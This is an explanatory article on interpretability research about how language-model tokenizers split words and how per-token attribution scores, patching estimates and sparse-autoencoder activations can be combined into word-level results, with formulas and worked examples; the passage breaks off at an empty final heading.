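# Aggregating attributions and feature activations across subword pieces

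## Tokens, split words and results reported per token

Interpretability research tries to explain why a language model produced a given output, including which parts of the prompt mattered, which internal components contributed, and what the model represented along the way. Most of its tools return results for each token. A token is an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary, the unit in which the model reads and writes text. It is often a whole word but sometimes only part of one. People who read the results usually want to know about words, such as whether "unbelievably" made the model more likely to label a review "positive", so someone has to convert the token results into word results. Different conversions can produce different answers from the same measurements, yet papers tend to give the conversion only a sentence or two in the methods section.

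### How a tokenizer cuts text

Before a model receives any text, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The usual algorithm is byte pair encoding (BPE), which virtually all current large language models use, according to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026). A pattern-matching rule first splits the text into pretokens, which are roughly words, numbers, punctuation marks and stretches of whitespace. In training, every pretoken starts as a string of single bytes. The algorithm finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often within the pretokens of the training corpus, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its target size. The tokenizer then applies these merges to any new text in the order they were learned.

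Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, a documentation page for a widely used model library, uses a toy corpus that shows how frequency affects which words are split. The corpus has "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The letters "u" and "g" are adjacent 20 times, so they merge first, followed by "u" and "n" with 16. The next two merges produce "hug" (15 occurrences, counting those inside "hugs") and "pun" (12). If the vocabulary is full at that point, the two most frequent words are single tokens, while "pug", "bun" and "hugs" are each split into two tokens, called pieces here and below. Real vocabularies are much larger (GPT-2's has 50,257 entries) but still limited, and the rarer words are the ones left without an entry.

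Since only counts matter, the cuts need not follow meaning. For example, Mistral's tokenizer cuts "genders" into "g" and "enders" (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Words, Broken Performance*). According to Schmidt and colleagues, 75–90% of pretokens come out as one token, so most running text poses no difficulty. The rest are not a random sample, though. In the sentence "Bacteria is winning the war against antibiotics", also from Pawar and colleagues, the tokenizer of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, splits only "Bacteria" (into three pieces) and "antibiotics" (into four). An explanation of the sentence would most likely be about those two words.

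The splitting rule that Schmidt and colleagues take from GPT-4o attaches a space to the front of the word that follows it. SentencePiece, a tokenization library, similarly writes the space as "▁" and keeps it inside the token, so the vocabulary can contain "▁hug" as an entry. A word in the middle of a sentence therefore normally begins with a token that includes a space, but the same word straight after a quotation mark does not, so the two are matched against the vocabulary as different strings.

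*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) lists how several tokenizers split the word "unbelievably" when it stands alone with no space in front. Llama-3, a family of open-weight models from Meta, splits it into "un", "belie" and "vably". Gemma-2 and Mistral split it into four pieces ("un", "bel", "iev", "ably"), so the number of pieces depends on the tokenizer as well as the word. Llama-3's pieces include "belie", an English verb with an unrelated meaning, and "vably", which has no meaning in English.

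The model turns each of these tokens into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. At every token position, it holds one activation vector per layer, which in Llama-3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream as it passes through the layers, because each layer reads it and adds something to it. The model therefore has three vectors for this one word at every layer. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "un" contains nothing about "belie", while the vector at "vably" can draw on the whole word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that models mostly combine a split word into one representation at its last piece, a process known as detokenization. The vectors at the other two positions remain, and interpretability tools return results for them as well.

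### Three kinds of per-token result

**Input attribution** gives every token in the prompt an attribution score, a number for how much that token contributed to a chosen output, such as the probability of the label "positive". One common method is integrated gradients. As the Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* explains, it starts from a neutral baseline input (all zeros, say, or padding tokens), moves in a straight line to the real input, and accumulates gradients along the way, a gradient being the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. Write $e$ for the vectors that represent the input tokens, $e'$ for the baseline vectors and $F$ for the chosen output. The score of token $i$ is then

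$$s_i = (e_i - e'_i)^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. A prompt of $T$ tokens yields $T$ scores, positive or negative, and a different output yields a different set of $T$ scores. The word "unbelievably" gets three scores, one for each of its tokens. Each token's score is itself a sum, since the product in the formula adds up a contribution from every entry of the token's vector.

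**Attribution patching** looks inside the model. It approximates a slower experiment, activation patching, which needs two prompts that differ in one key detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with Mary as the giver. The experimenter copies a single activation from one run into the other and records how far the output moves from one name to the other. Each copy costs a fresh run of the model, and there can be a great many activations to copy: Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion for the neurons of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

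$$\hat I(c,t) = \big(a'_{c,t} - a_{c,t}\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{c,t}} .$$

Here $a_{c,t}$ is the activation of component $c$ (an attention head, a neuron, or the residual stream at some layer) at position $t$, $a'_{c,t}$ is its value on the other prompt, and $L$ is the measure of the output. The result is a grid with one number for each component and position, so "unbelievably" has three numbers per component.

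The estimate treats the model as linear around the current activation, and its errors can be large. Nanda found it decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, but bad for a whole residual stream. In an experiment on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the error to four components. Many published results also don't give separate scores for each position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, sums each component's score over all positions. This is valid under the linear approximation, where a component's score across all positions equals the sum of its scores at each one. But readers can't recover from the sum which word a component was responding to.

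**A sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second, separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit is a latent, which many papers call a feature. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), an activation vector $h$ becomes a code $z$ and then a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = g(W_d z + b_d).$$

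Training pushes $\hat h$ towards $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. The code $z$ is much longer than $h$. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, has versions with roughly 32,000 and 128,000 latents, 8 and 32 times the length of the activation vector. Researchers interpret a latent by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly.

An SAE of this kind encodes each position independently, so any context must come from the underlying model. *Latent Terms* (2026), which builds a search index from SAE codes, states this explicitly. If a latent at "vably" responds to the meaning of the whole word, that is because the model had already moved the information there. A prompt of $T$ tokens gives $T$ sparse vectors, so "unbelievably" gets three, and a given latent may be active in all, some or none of them. The usual displays also show activations per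 token. When Google DeepMind (2024) presented Gemma Scope, its SAEs for the Gemma models, it illustrated a latent for idioms by shading tokens according to how strongly the latent fired. An idiom is a property of a phrase, but the shading picked out individual tokens, such as "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and "socks" in "knock their socks off".

### One word with several positions, one word with several tokens

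One obstacle to drawing conclusions about a word from per-token results is that a split word occupies several positions and so has several results. The Alan Turing Institute lists this as a limitation of integrated gradients, since the pieces of one word can have different scores, which makes the output hard to read at word level. *DePass* (2025), which proposes an attribution method of the same name, shows a row of tokens containing "Catal" and "onia" next to a row of words containing "Catalonia". It notes that scores may be spread over a word's pieces, but that a high score on one piece can also mark what triggered the model's memory of the full word. An uneven pattern may therefore be informative or an accident of the split, and a single score for "Catalonia" does not show which.

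One word can also have several alternative tokens, for variants that differ only in leading space or capitalization. In the lists of Dillitzer and colleagues, "running" and "Running" are each a different single token for Llama-3. Neither word is split, so there are no pieces to combine within a sentence, but results for "running" across a corpus will be spread across at least two vocabulary entries. Leading spaces add more entries, and *Say Anything but This* (2026) reports that pairs of tokens differing only in that space make up a substantial part of model vocabularies.

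The same word can have both problems. Pawar and colleagues point out that Mistral's tokenizer keeps "Hollywood" whole but splits "hollywood" into "hol", "ly" and "wood". Llama-3 splits "UNBELIEVABLY" into six pieces ("UN", "BEL", "IE", "V", "AB", "LY"), none of which appears in the lowercase split. Combining the scores of a word's pieces and identifying its variants require separate methods, since neither method solves both problems.

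The model receives a list of token IDs, which doesn't include pretoken boundaries except where a leading space indicates one. An analyst who wants a result for a whole word has to decide which tokens belong to it and then choose an aggregation rule, which combines their values into one. Better measurement would not remove either decision. The attribution method defines only a score for each piece. Suppose the three pieces of "unbelievably" have attribution scores of 0.1, 0.5 and −0.3 (invented figures). Their sum is 0.3, their mean is 0.1, their maximum is 0.5, and the last piece's score is −0.3. All four results are correctly calculated from the same scores, but the first three suggest that the word counted for the output, and the last suggests that it counted against it.

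Published papers differ in how they handle the scores of a word's pieces. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the pieces' SHAP values, which are based on a game-theory method for dividing credit. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) also measures which words mattered to a model, but takes the mean. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) reports that earlier attribution work on text generation used averages, maxima or separate scores for each piece. For SAEs, *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) keeps only the leftmost piece of each word, because the word's identity supposedly first becomes available to the model there. That is hard to accept for "unbelievably", since the model at "un" has not yet processed the rest of the word. It also fits poorly with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the model combines a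 word's pieces at the last one.

The choice of how to combine scores can determine whether a result looks significant. Pawar and colleagues worked one level up from subword pieces, combining scores for words into a score for a whole text. They gave each split word a penalty for how badly the tokenizer had broken it, then tested whether the texts that a model got wrong had higher penalties than the texts it got right. For the Phi model on a set of grade-school math problems, one of their penalties gave a p-value of 0.009 when they summed it over the words of a problem and 0.666 when they averaged it. However, a sum grows with the length of the text, and on these problems the number of tokens alone separated right answers from wrong ones even more sharply, so length may explain much of the significant result.

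## Where a model assembles a split word

The simplest way to get one value for a split word is to keep only the value at its last piece. Li and Subramani (2025) did this with activation vectors in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, a study of how 25 models represent words in six languages, because earlier work had located word-level meaning at the last piece. That work consists mostly of experiments on English text, with models of up to about 8 billion parameters. It makes a good case for using the last piece's activations in the middle layers, but a much weaker case for using its input scores.

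Each layer of a model has an attention block, which copies information between positions, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The last piece of a word is the first position that can draw on the whole word, but every later position can too. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine whether the model builds the word at the last piece or leaves the pieces separate until a later position uses them.

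### Evidence that the last piece comes to stand for the word

Kaplan and colleagues first checked whether the last piece's vector distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits, made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. It reached 89% accuracy on the last piece's vector at layer 13, but only 61% on the second-to-last piece of words with three or more pieces. Guessing would give 50%.

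They then tried to recover the word itself. They inserted the vector at its last piece into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice, and checked whether the model wrote the original word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, it did so for 64% of naturally split words. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the original word. Either the model never forms a single representation of each of those words, or it forms one that this method can't recover.

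Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) provide a different kind of evidence in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the token at a position and the tokens just before it from the vector at that position. The probes' accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers at the last position of a multi-token word, but not at other positions. Llama-2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and the pattern implies that the vector at "astern" soon stops revealing "he", or even "astern" itself.

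Feucht and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with the word. The probes show only that the pieces became harder to read, so this interpretation depends on results like those of Kaplan and colleagues. The effect is also an average over about 80,000 words, and it identifies individual words poorly. When the team used it to pick words out of running text, they found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words.

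If a word's meaning is stored at its last piece, later layers should retrieve it from there. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that do this. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane" (split into "window", "p" and "ane") from earlier in a text, some heads attend to "window", the next token to be copied, while others attend to "ane", the end of the word. Disabling the second group damaged translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms, but left verbatim copying intact. Attention can also spread to the earlier pieces, possibly because "window" and "p" are already enough to guess the word. The 2024 paper has a similar caveat about names, that a model may have identified the Eiffel Tower after only "The", "E" and "iff".

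Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied how the last piece of a split word comes to attend to the earlier pieces. Without running the model on any text, they used the weights of the first attention layer in the smallest GPT-2 model to calculate how strongly each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries would attract attention from a given token. For "iens", the top candidate in one head was "sap" with a leading space, which completes "sapiens", and the second was "Al", which completes "Aliens". The position weights separately favour nearby tokens, so attention tends to go to tokens that are both close and likely to form a word with the current one.

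These weights account for only part of detokenization. Kamoda and colleagues could not explain how the model avoids merging a single-token word with its neighbours. Their analysis also covers only one layer of one small model.

### How the pieces are combined

None of these studies separates attention's contribution from the MLP's. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, did so by taking words that the tokenizer keeps whole and splitting them by hand. For example, "table" is one token for Llama-2-7B, but the same letters can also enter the model as "ta" and "ble". The model's treatment of the intact word then serves as a reference for the split one.

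Their measure of success is canonicity, the cosine similarity between the two versions' vectors late in the model:

$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{intact}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{intact}} \rVert} .$$

Here $h_{\text{split}}$ is the residual stream at the last piece of the split word, and $h_{\text{intact}}$ is the one at the single token. Both come from layer $n-2$ of an $n$-layer model (layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2-7B). A value near 1 means the two vectors point in nearly the same direction and the model has in effect rebuilt the word. The last layer is unsuitable because it reshapes the vector to predict the next token. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so their "Layer 1" is the second layer.

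They next collected over 12,000 pairs of two-piece words that shared a piece, where one word succeeded and the other failed. Some pairs share the last piece, such as "po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" (0.48). Others share the first, such as "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). In each pair, they copied one activation at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the failed run's final vector moved towards the successful word. A score of 0% means the copy changed nothing. In the first example, 100% would mean that the "err|or" run ends up as close to the intact "poor" as the "po|or" run does.

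When the two words share a last piece, the runs differ at that piece only in what reaches it from the first piece. Copying the attention output of Layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component at any layer. Almost all of this effect came from the content that attention copied from the first piece's position, and hardly any came from changes in which positions it attended to. The effect was fairly specific to split words. On a comparable measure, the same operation closed 51% of the gap for them but only 6% for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat".

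When both runs share a first piece, attention delivers nearly the same information in each, and copying its output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of Layer 1's MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in a signal from the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already at that position. The two 53% figures come from different sets of pairs and are not shares of one total.

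The model combines the pieces at the last one. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output at that position down to zero, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78, while scaling it at the first piece made almost no difference. This is the most direct support for last-piece reading in any of these studies, because it comes from changing the computation rather than decoding a vector afterwards.

Copying the activations also changed the model's predictions. In pairs with a shared last piece, the failed run's top prediction matched that for the partner's intact word 3.5% of the time before the attention output was replaced and 27.6% afterwards. For successful splits, the rate was 60.4%, so Layer 1 accounts for much of the assembly but not all of it.

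In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along. Busigin and Pinter took successful runs and replaced the activations at the middle positions with those from failed runs that had the same tokens there. Canonicity at the last piece dropped by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The middle positions must therefore have been carrying something from the first piece as well as their own content.

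Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, reached a compatible result with a cruder method. They fed text to three models one character at a time and blocked attention among the characters of each original token. Blocking it in the first five layers made the original tokens harder to recover from the hidden states in all three models. Blocking it from an early layer onwards also substantially reduced accuracy on question-answering tests, while blocking it only in the later layers reduced accuracy much less. The experiment shows that the pieces must exchange information early, but it doesn't show where the result ends up, because the main recovery score counts a token as found if it appears at any position in the text.

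### How many layers it takes

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on twelve models from eight families and found both stages in all of them. The number of layers varied with how a model represents position. Models with rotary encoding, such as Llama and Gemma, where attention depends on the distance between two tokens, assemble a word over 1 to 5 layers. Older models such as GPT-2, which add a learned vector for each absolute position, take 5 to 10. BLOOM, which uses ALiBi to penalize attention by distance, falls in between. The table gives the first layer, counting from zero, at which the vector at the last piece carries enough to close 80% of the gap.

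| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Layer 4 is therefore late enough to read the last piece of a two-piece word in Llama-2-7B, slightly early for a four-piece word in the same model, and far too early for almost any split word in GPT-2 XL. Kamoda and colleagues' finding suggests that first-layer attention in the GPT-2 family may already attend to the right partner piece, but the GPT-2 figures show that most of the assembly happens in later layers.

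Busigin and Pinter single out position encoding because model size, depth, tokenizer and training data did not separate the fast models from the slow ones. They propose that relative positions let an attention head find the preceding token in one step, whereas a model with absolute positions must first compute which token that is. This explanation fits all twelve models, but they have not tested it.

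### When assembly fails

Some splits never recombine properly. Busigin and Pinter compare two ways of cutting "advanced". After "ad|vanced", Llama-2-7B's predictions are close to those for the intact word, with continuations such as "technology". After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet". This second split fails even though it looks better to a reader, because it separates the verb from its ending. Similarly, "show|n" leads to "ights", while "sh|own" works. The paper chose these extreme cases as illustrations, but they suggest that readers can't reliably judge from the look of the pieces whether a model has put a word back together.

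Canonicity is a strong but imperfect indicator of whether the model behaves the same after a split word as after the intact one. Busigin and Pinter ranked all the splits by canonicity and compared the model's top next-token prediction after each split with its prediction after the intact word. The two predictions agreed 78% of the time in the top fifth of splits and 24% of the time in the bottom fifth. Even a well-assembled word therefore gives a different top prediction in about one case in five.

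The outcome is largely determined in the early layers. A single direction in the vector at the last piece, read at layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, separated the top fifth from the bottom fifth with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure.) Across the twelve models, the AUROC for isolated words ranged from 0.76 to 0.94. An analyst could in principle use such a probe to flag words whose last piece is not worth reading, but nobody has shown that it works on words the tokenizer itself splits, which are the ones that most need checking.

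The study is limited to words that have their own token, because canonicity compares a split word with its intact version. Canonicity is therefore undefined for "unbelievably" in Llama-3, and for most rare words, technical terms and names. The experiments also cover only English. Because they measure similarity to the model's own vector for the intact word, a model could conceivably represent a split word adequately in some other form and still score badly.

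For naturally split words, there is less evidence, and it comes from decoding. Besides Kaplan and colleagues' 64%, there is *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026), which applied a similar method to fourteen languages and found that models often build a word up in stages. For example, the name "Layla" enters their model as "L", "ay" and "la". Decoding at "ay" already gives "Lay" in the first layer, and the full name appears at "la" in the fifth. So the complete word forms at the last piece, but the earlier positions hold more than fragments, and a reading taken at "ay" could return a different English word.

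Mehta and colleagues also used these vectors to create new vocabulary entries. The entries performed poorly in languages the model does not officially support, which the researchers attributed to weaker internal representations. Last-piece reading may be less reliable in those languages for the same reason.

### What to read at the last piece

For an activation vector, the last piece is a reasonable default if the layer is deep enough for the model to have assembled the word but not so deep that the word has become hard to recover. When Kaplan and colleagues decoded naturally split words in Llama-2-7B, their success peaked around layers 5 to 7 and then declined. Li and Subramani found a similar decline when they trained classifiers to identify a word's dictionary form. In English, accuracy started between 80% and 100% and fell with depth in every group of models, and in Turkish the average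 dropped from 95% to 25%. A last-piece vector from a late layer may contain more information about the next token than about the word. The same limits on depth apply to a sparse-autoencoder latent read at the last piece, since it is computed from that vector alone.

The main alternative to using the last piece's vector is to average the vectors of all the pieces. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared the first piece, the last piece and the average in eight models, and reports that averaging gave the most consistent results across conditions. The most consistent method is not necessarily the most accurate, however, and some of the items compared were phrases of two or more words. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the sum of the vectors of a word's two pieces aligns with the vector of the whole word, to a degree that depends on the model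 family. But the sum includes the last piece, which may account for much of the match. Neither result shows that the last piece is the wrong place to look, though both are reasons to check whether a finding holds under a different aggregation rule.

None of this carries over to input attribution, which scores each token as it enters the model, before attention has moved information between positions. At that stage, the last piece contains no information about the others. For example, "po|or" and "err|or" end in the same token, so if the model responds differently to the two words in otherwise identical sentences, the difference must come from the first piece. The score of "or" may still vary between the two sentences, because gradients depend on the rest of the input, but it excludes whatever "po" or "err" contributed. In "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the first piece is the same and the last piece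 makes the difference. An analyst who reports only the last piece's score therefore leaves out part of the word's input, even if the model later assembles the whole word at that position.

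## Combining the input scores of a word's pieces

Computing a word's input score takes two steps. The first combines the scores for the entries of a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input, into one score for the token. The second combines the scores of the word's pieces into one score for the word. If the first step discards the sign, the second can't distinguish a piece that supported the output from one that counted against it.

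### From embedding entries to one score per token

Write $u_{ik}$ for the contribution that integrated gradients assigns to entry $k$ of token $i$'s embedding, and $d$ for the number of entries. The usual ways to reduce these to a token score are the sum, the mean and the L2 norm:

$$s_i^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{ik}, \qquad s_i^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{ik}, \qquad s_i^{L_2} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{ik}^2}.$$

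Suppose an embedding has two entries, with contributions of 0.3 and −0.4. Their sum is −0.1 and their mean is −0.05, so the token counted slightly against the output by both measures. The L2 norm is 0.5. Because a norm is never negative, it measures how strongly the token was involved but not whether it counted for or against the output. Summing absolute values also loses the sign.

Whether a token's score is the sum or the mean over its embedding entries makes little difference. Every token in a model has the same number of entries, so the mean is the sum divided by a constant, and both rank the tokens identically. Words have different numbers of pieces, though, so summing and averaging over pieces can rank words differently.

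Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared the mean with the L2 norm on a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They scored a sentence and its translation with the same multilingual model and correlated the scores of matching words, reasoning that a faithful method should treat similar inputs alike. For integrated gradients, the correlation was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the norm. For a simpler method that multiplies each input by its gradient, the correlation was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the norm. The norm also agreed better with the words people had highlighted as important.

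These results are weaker evidence for the norm than they seem. One of the methods compared uses only a layer's activations, not the model's output, yet with the L2 norm it reached a correlation of 0.70. Scores can therefore agree across translations because of stable properties of the words, whether or not those words affected the model's decision. The human highlights have a different bias, because they mark whether a word is important but not whether it supports or opposes the decision. A method that correctly gives an opposing word a large negative score is therefore penalized for ranking it last. When Zaman and Belinkov instead deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured the fall in the model's confidence, integrated gradients did about equally well with the mean (0.304) and the norm (0.310). They consider that test too noisy to distinguish the methods, because deletion produces unnatural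 text.

The norm is a reasonable choice for checking whether a token mattered at all, but determining whether it raised or lowered the output requires the sum or the mean.

### The aggregation rules

Let a word have $n$ pieces with token scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The table defines six common aggregation rules and a seventh, the sum of positive parts, which appears in recent work on longer passages.

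| Rule | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_p s_p$ | How much did all the pieces together contribute? |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_p s_p$ | How much did a piece of this word contribute on average? |
| Maximum | $\max_p s_p$ | How much did the most supportive piece contribute? |
| Signed maximum | $s_{p^*}$, where $p^* = \arg\max_p \lvert s_p \rvert$ | What did the most influential piece contribute, in either direction? |
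| First piece | $s_1$ | How much did the start of the word contribute? |
| Last piece | $s_n$ | How much did the end of the word contribute? |
| Sum of positive parts | $\sum_p \max(s_p, 0)$ | How much support did the pieces give, ignoring any opposition? |

The sum, the mean and the sum of positive parts combine the scores of a word's pieces, while the other methods keep one piece's score and discard the rest.

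Two examples with invented scores show how the rules can disagree. In the first, a model labels a review containing "unbelievably dull" as "negative". The attribution scores for that label are +0.50 for "un", −0.10 for "belie" and +0.20 for "vably", while "dull" is a single token with +0.35. The second example is "fearless" in a review labelled "positive", assuming the tokenizer splits the word into "fear" (−0.40) and "less" (+0.40).

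| Rule | "unbelievably" | "dull" | Ranked first | "fearless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.35 | "unbelievably" | 0 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.35 | "dull" | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.35 | "unbelievably" | 0.40 |
| Signed maximum | 0.50 | 0.35 | "unbelievably" | −0.40 or 0.40 |
| First piece | 0.50 | 0.35 | "unbelievably" | −0.40 |
| Last piece | 0.20 | 0.35 | "dull" | 0.40 |
| Sum of positive parts | 0.70 | 0.35 | "unbelievably" | 0.40 |

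An analyst looking for the word that did most to make the review negative would pick "unbelievably" under the sum or the maximum, and "dull" under the mean or the last piece. The mean and the last piece coincidentally both give "unbelievably" a score of 0.20. If "belie" scored −0.70 instead of −0.10, the mean would fall to zero, while the last piece's score would stay at 0.20.

For "fearless", the sum and the mean are both zero, the same as for a word the model did not use. Zero is the correct net contribution, but it hides two large contributions that cancel. With the signed maximum, the two pieces tie in magnitude, so the sign of the result depends on which one the software picks. Even without an exact tie, scores of 0.41 and −0.40 would give a positive word score, and a slight change in the input could make it negative. Reporting the sum of absolute values next to the plain sum exposes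 such cases, because the absolute sum is 0.80 for "fearless" and zero for an unused word.

### Why the sum preserves completeness

Integrated gradients has the property of completeness, meaning that all the token scores add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the real input. This follows from the chain rule. Along the line from the baseline $e'$ to the real input $e$, the output changes at the rate

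$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big) = \sum_i (e_i - e'_i)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}.$$

Integrating the left side gives $F(e) - F(e')$. Integrating each term on the right gives that token's score $s_i$, so

$$\sum_i s_i = F(e) - F(e').$$

Now treat a whole word as the unit. Let $B$ be the set of positions its pieces occupy, and stack their embeddings into one long vector $e_B$. The integrated-gradients score of that block is

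$$s_B = (e_B - e'_B)^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_B}\, d\alpha = \sum_{i \in B} s_i ,$$

because the product of two stacked vectors is the sum of the products of their parts. The sum of the pieces' scores is therefore the score that integrated gradients would have given the word if it had treated the embeddings as one block from the start. Since every token belongs to exactly one word, the word scores also add up to $F(e) - F(e')$. The same argument covers phrases and sentences.

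No such identity holds for the mean or the maximum. If every other token in the example review scores zero, the output differs from the baseline by 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95, but the word means add up to only 0.55 and the maxima to 0.85. The missing 0.40 or 0.10 isn't assigned to any other word, and a reader who sees only the word scores can't tell that it is missing. If the author also reports the number of pieces in each word, the reader can convert a mean back into a sum, but not a maximum.

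Completeness also requires the first reduction to preserve sign. L2 norms of token contributions don't add up to the change in the output, so summing them over pieces doesn't restore completeness. Plain gradients aren't complete either. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), a study of explanations for text classifiers, therefore sums gradient-based scores only for methods whose scores add up to the output, such as integrated gradients.

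With a finite number of integration steps, the sum of all token scores will differ slightly from $F(e) - F(e')$. An analyst can check the difference before merging any scores. If it is large, the remedy is to use more steps, because no aggregation rule will correct the error.

Completeness is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The sum divides up the change along one particular path from the baseline, and it need not match what happens when someone removes the whole word. Nor does it put split and unsplit words on an equal footing. Suppose an output depends on three tokens all being present, so that $F = x_1 x_2 x_3$, where each $x$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Integrated gradients gives each token

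$$\int_0^1 \alpha^2 \, d\alpha = \frac{1}{3}.$$

If the first two tokens are pieces of one word, that word gets 2/3 of the credit and the other word gets 1/3, even though the output depends equally on both words. If the tokenizer had kept the first word whole, the output would be a product of two terms and each word would get 1/2.

With SHAP, which averages a token's effect over many subsets of the other tokens, summing the pieces' scores still preserves the total, but the sum no longer equals the score the word would get as a single unit. In the three-token example, SHAP also gives each token 1/3, so the split word's pieces sum to 2/3. If the analyst instead defines the word as a single unit before running SHAP, it gets 1/2. Zafar and colleagues justify summing SHAP scores by assuming that the features are independent, an assumption that fits pieces of the same word poorly.

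Their experiments also show that summing token scores can make rankings less stable. They ran SHAP ten times on the same inputs and measured how much the top-ranked items overlapped between runs. Sentence rankings made by summing token scores overlapped less than the token rankings in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they computed SHAP directly on whole sentences, the sentence rankings were more stable than the token rankings in all 12. SHAP estimates come from a sample of subsets, and errors in the token estimates may build up when the scores are summed.

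### How the number of pieces affects a word's score

The bias depends on whether the scores have signs. Absolute values and norms can't cancel, so their sum grows with every piece. If every piece has an unsigned score of about 0.1, a one-token word gets about 0.1 and a six-piece word gets about 0.6, even though each of its pieces scored about the same as the one-token word. Rankings based on such sums will favour rare words, which tend to split into more pieces.

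There is a way to combine L2 norms with less inflation. If $s_p$ is the norm for piece $p$, then the norm of the whole word's contributions, stacked as one block, is

$$s_B^{L_2} = \sqrt{\sum_p s_p^2}.$$

Six pieces of 0.1 now give about 0.24. The score still rises with the number of pieces, but only as its square root. The maximum usually grows more slowly, but it is also biased towards long words, because six pieces have more chances than one to produce an unusually high score.

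The mean has the opposite bias, because it dilutes the scores of words with more pieces. If one piece of a three-piece word scores 0.60 and the other two score zero, the word's mean is 0.20, while a one-token word with the same influence gets 0.60. The size of this dilution depends on spelling details unrelated to the model's decision. If "unbelievably" (three pieces in Llama-3) and "UNBELIEVABLY" (six) both contributed 0.60 in total, their means would be 0.20 and 0.10. An analyst who tallies word scores over a corpus would find the capitalized form half as important.

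Signed sums avoid both problems on average, but their random error still grows with the number of pieces. If the errors in the pieces' scores are independent and similar in size, it grows with the square root of that number. Words split into many pieces may then rank highest or lowest partly because their scores are the noisiest.

Checking whether words with more pieces rank higher is useful, but a correlation doesn't prove that the rule is at fault, because split words often carry much of a sentence's information. Comparing words with the same number of pieces is a better test. If "antibiotics" outranks other four-piece words as well as shorter ones, its number of pieces is unlikely to explain its rank.

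### What researchers use

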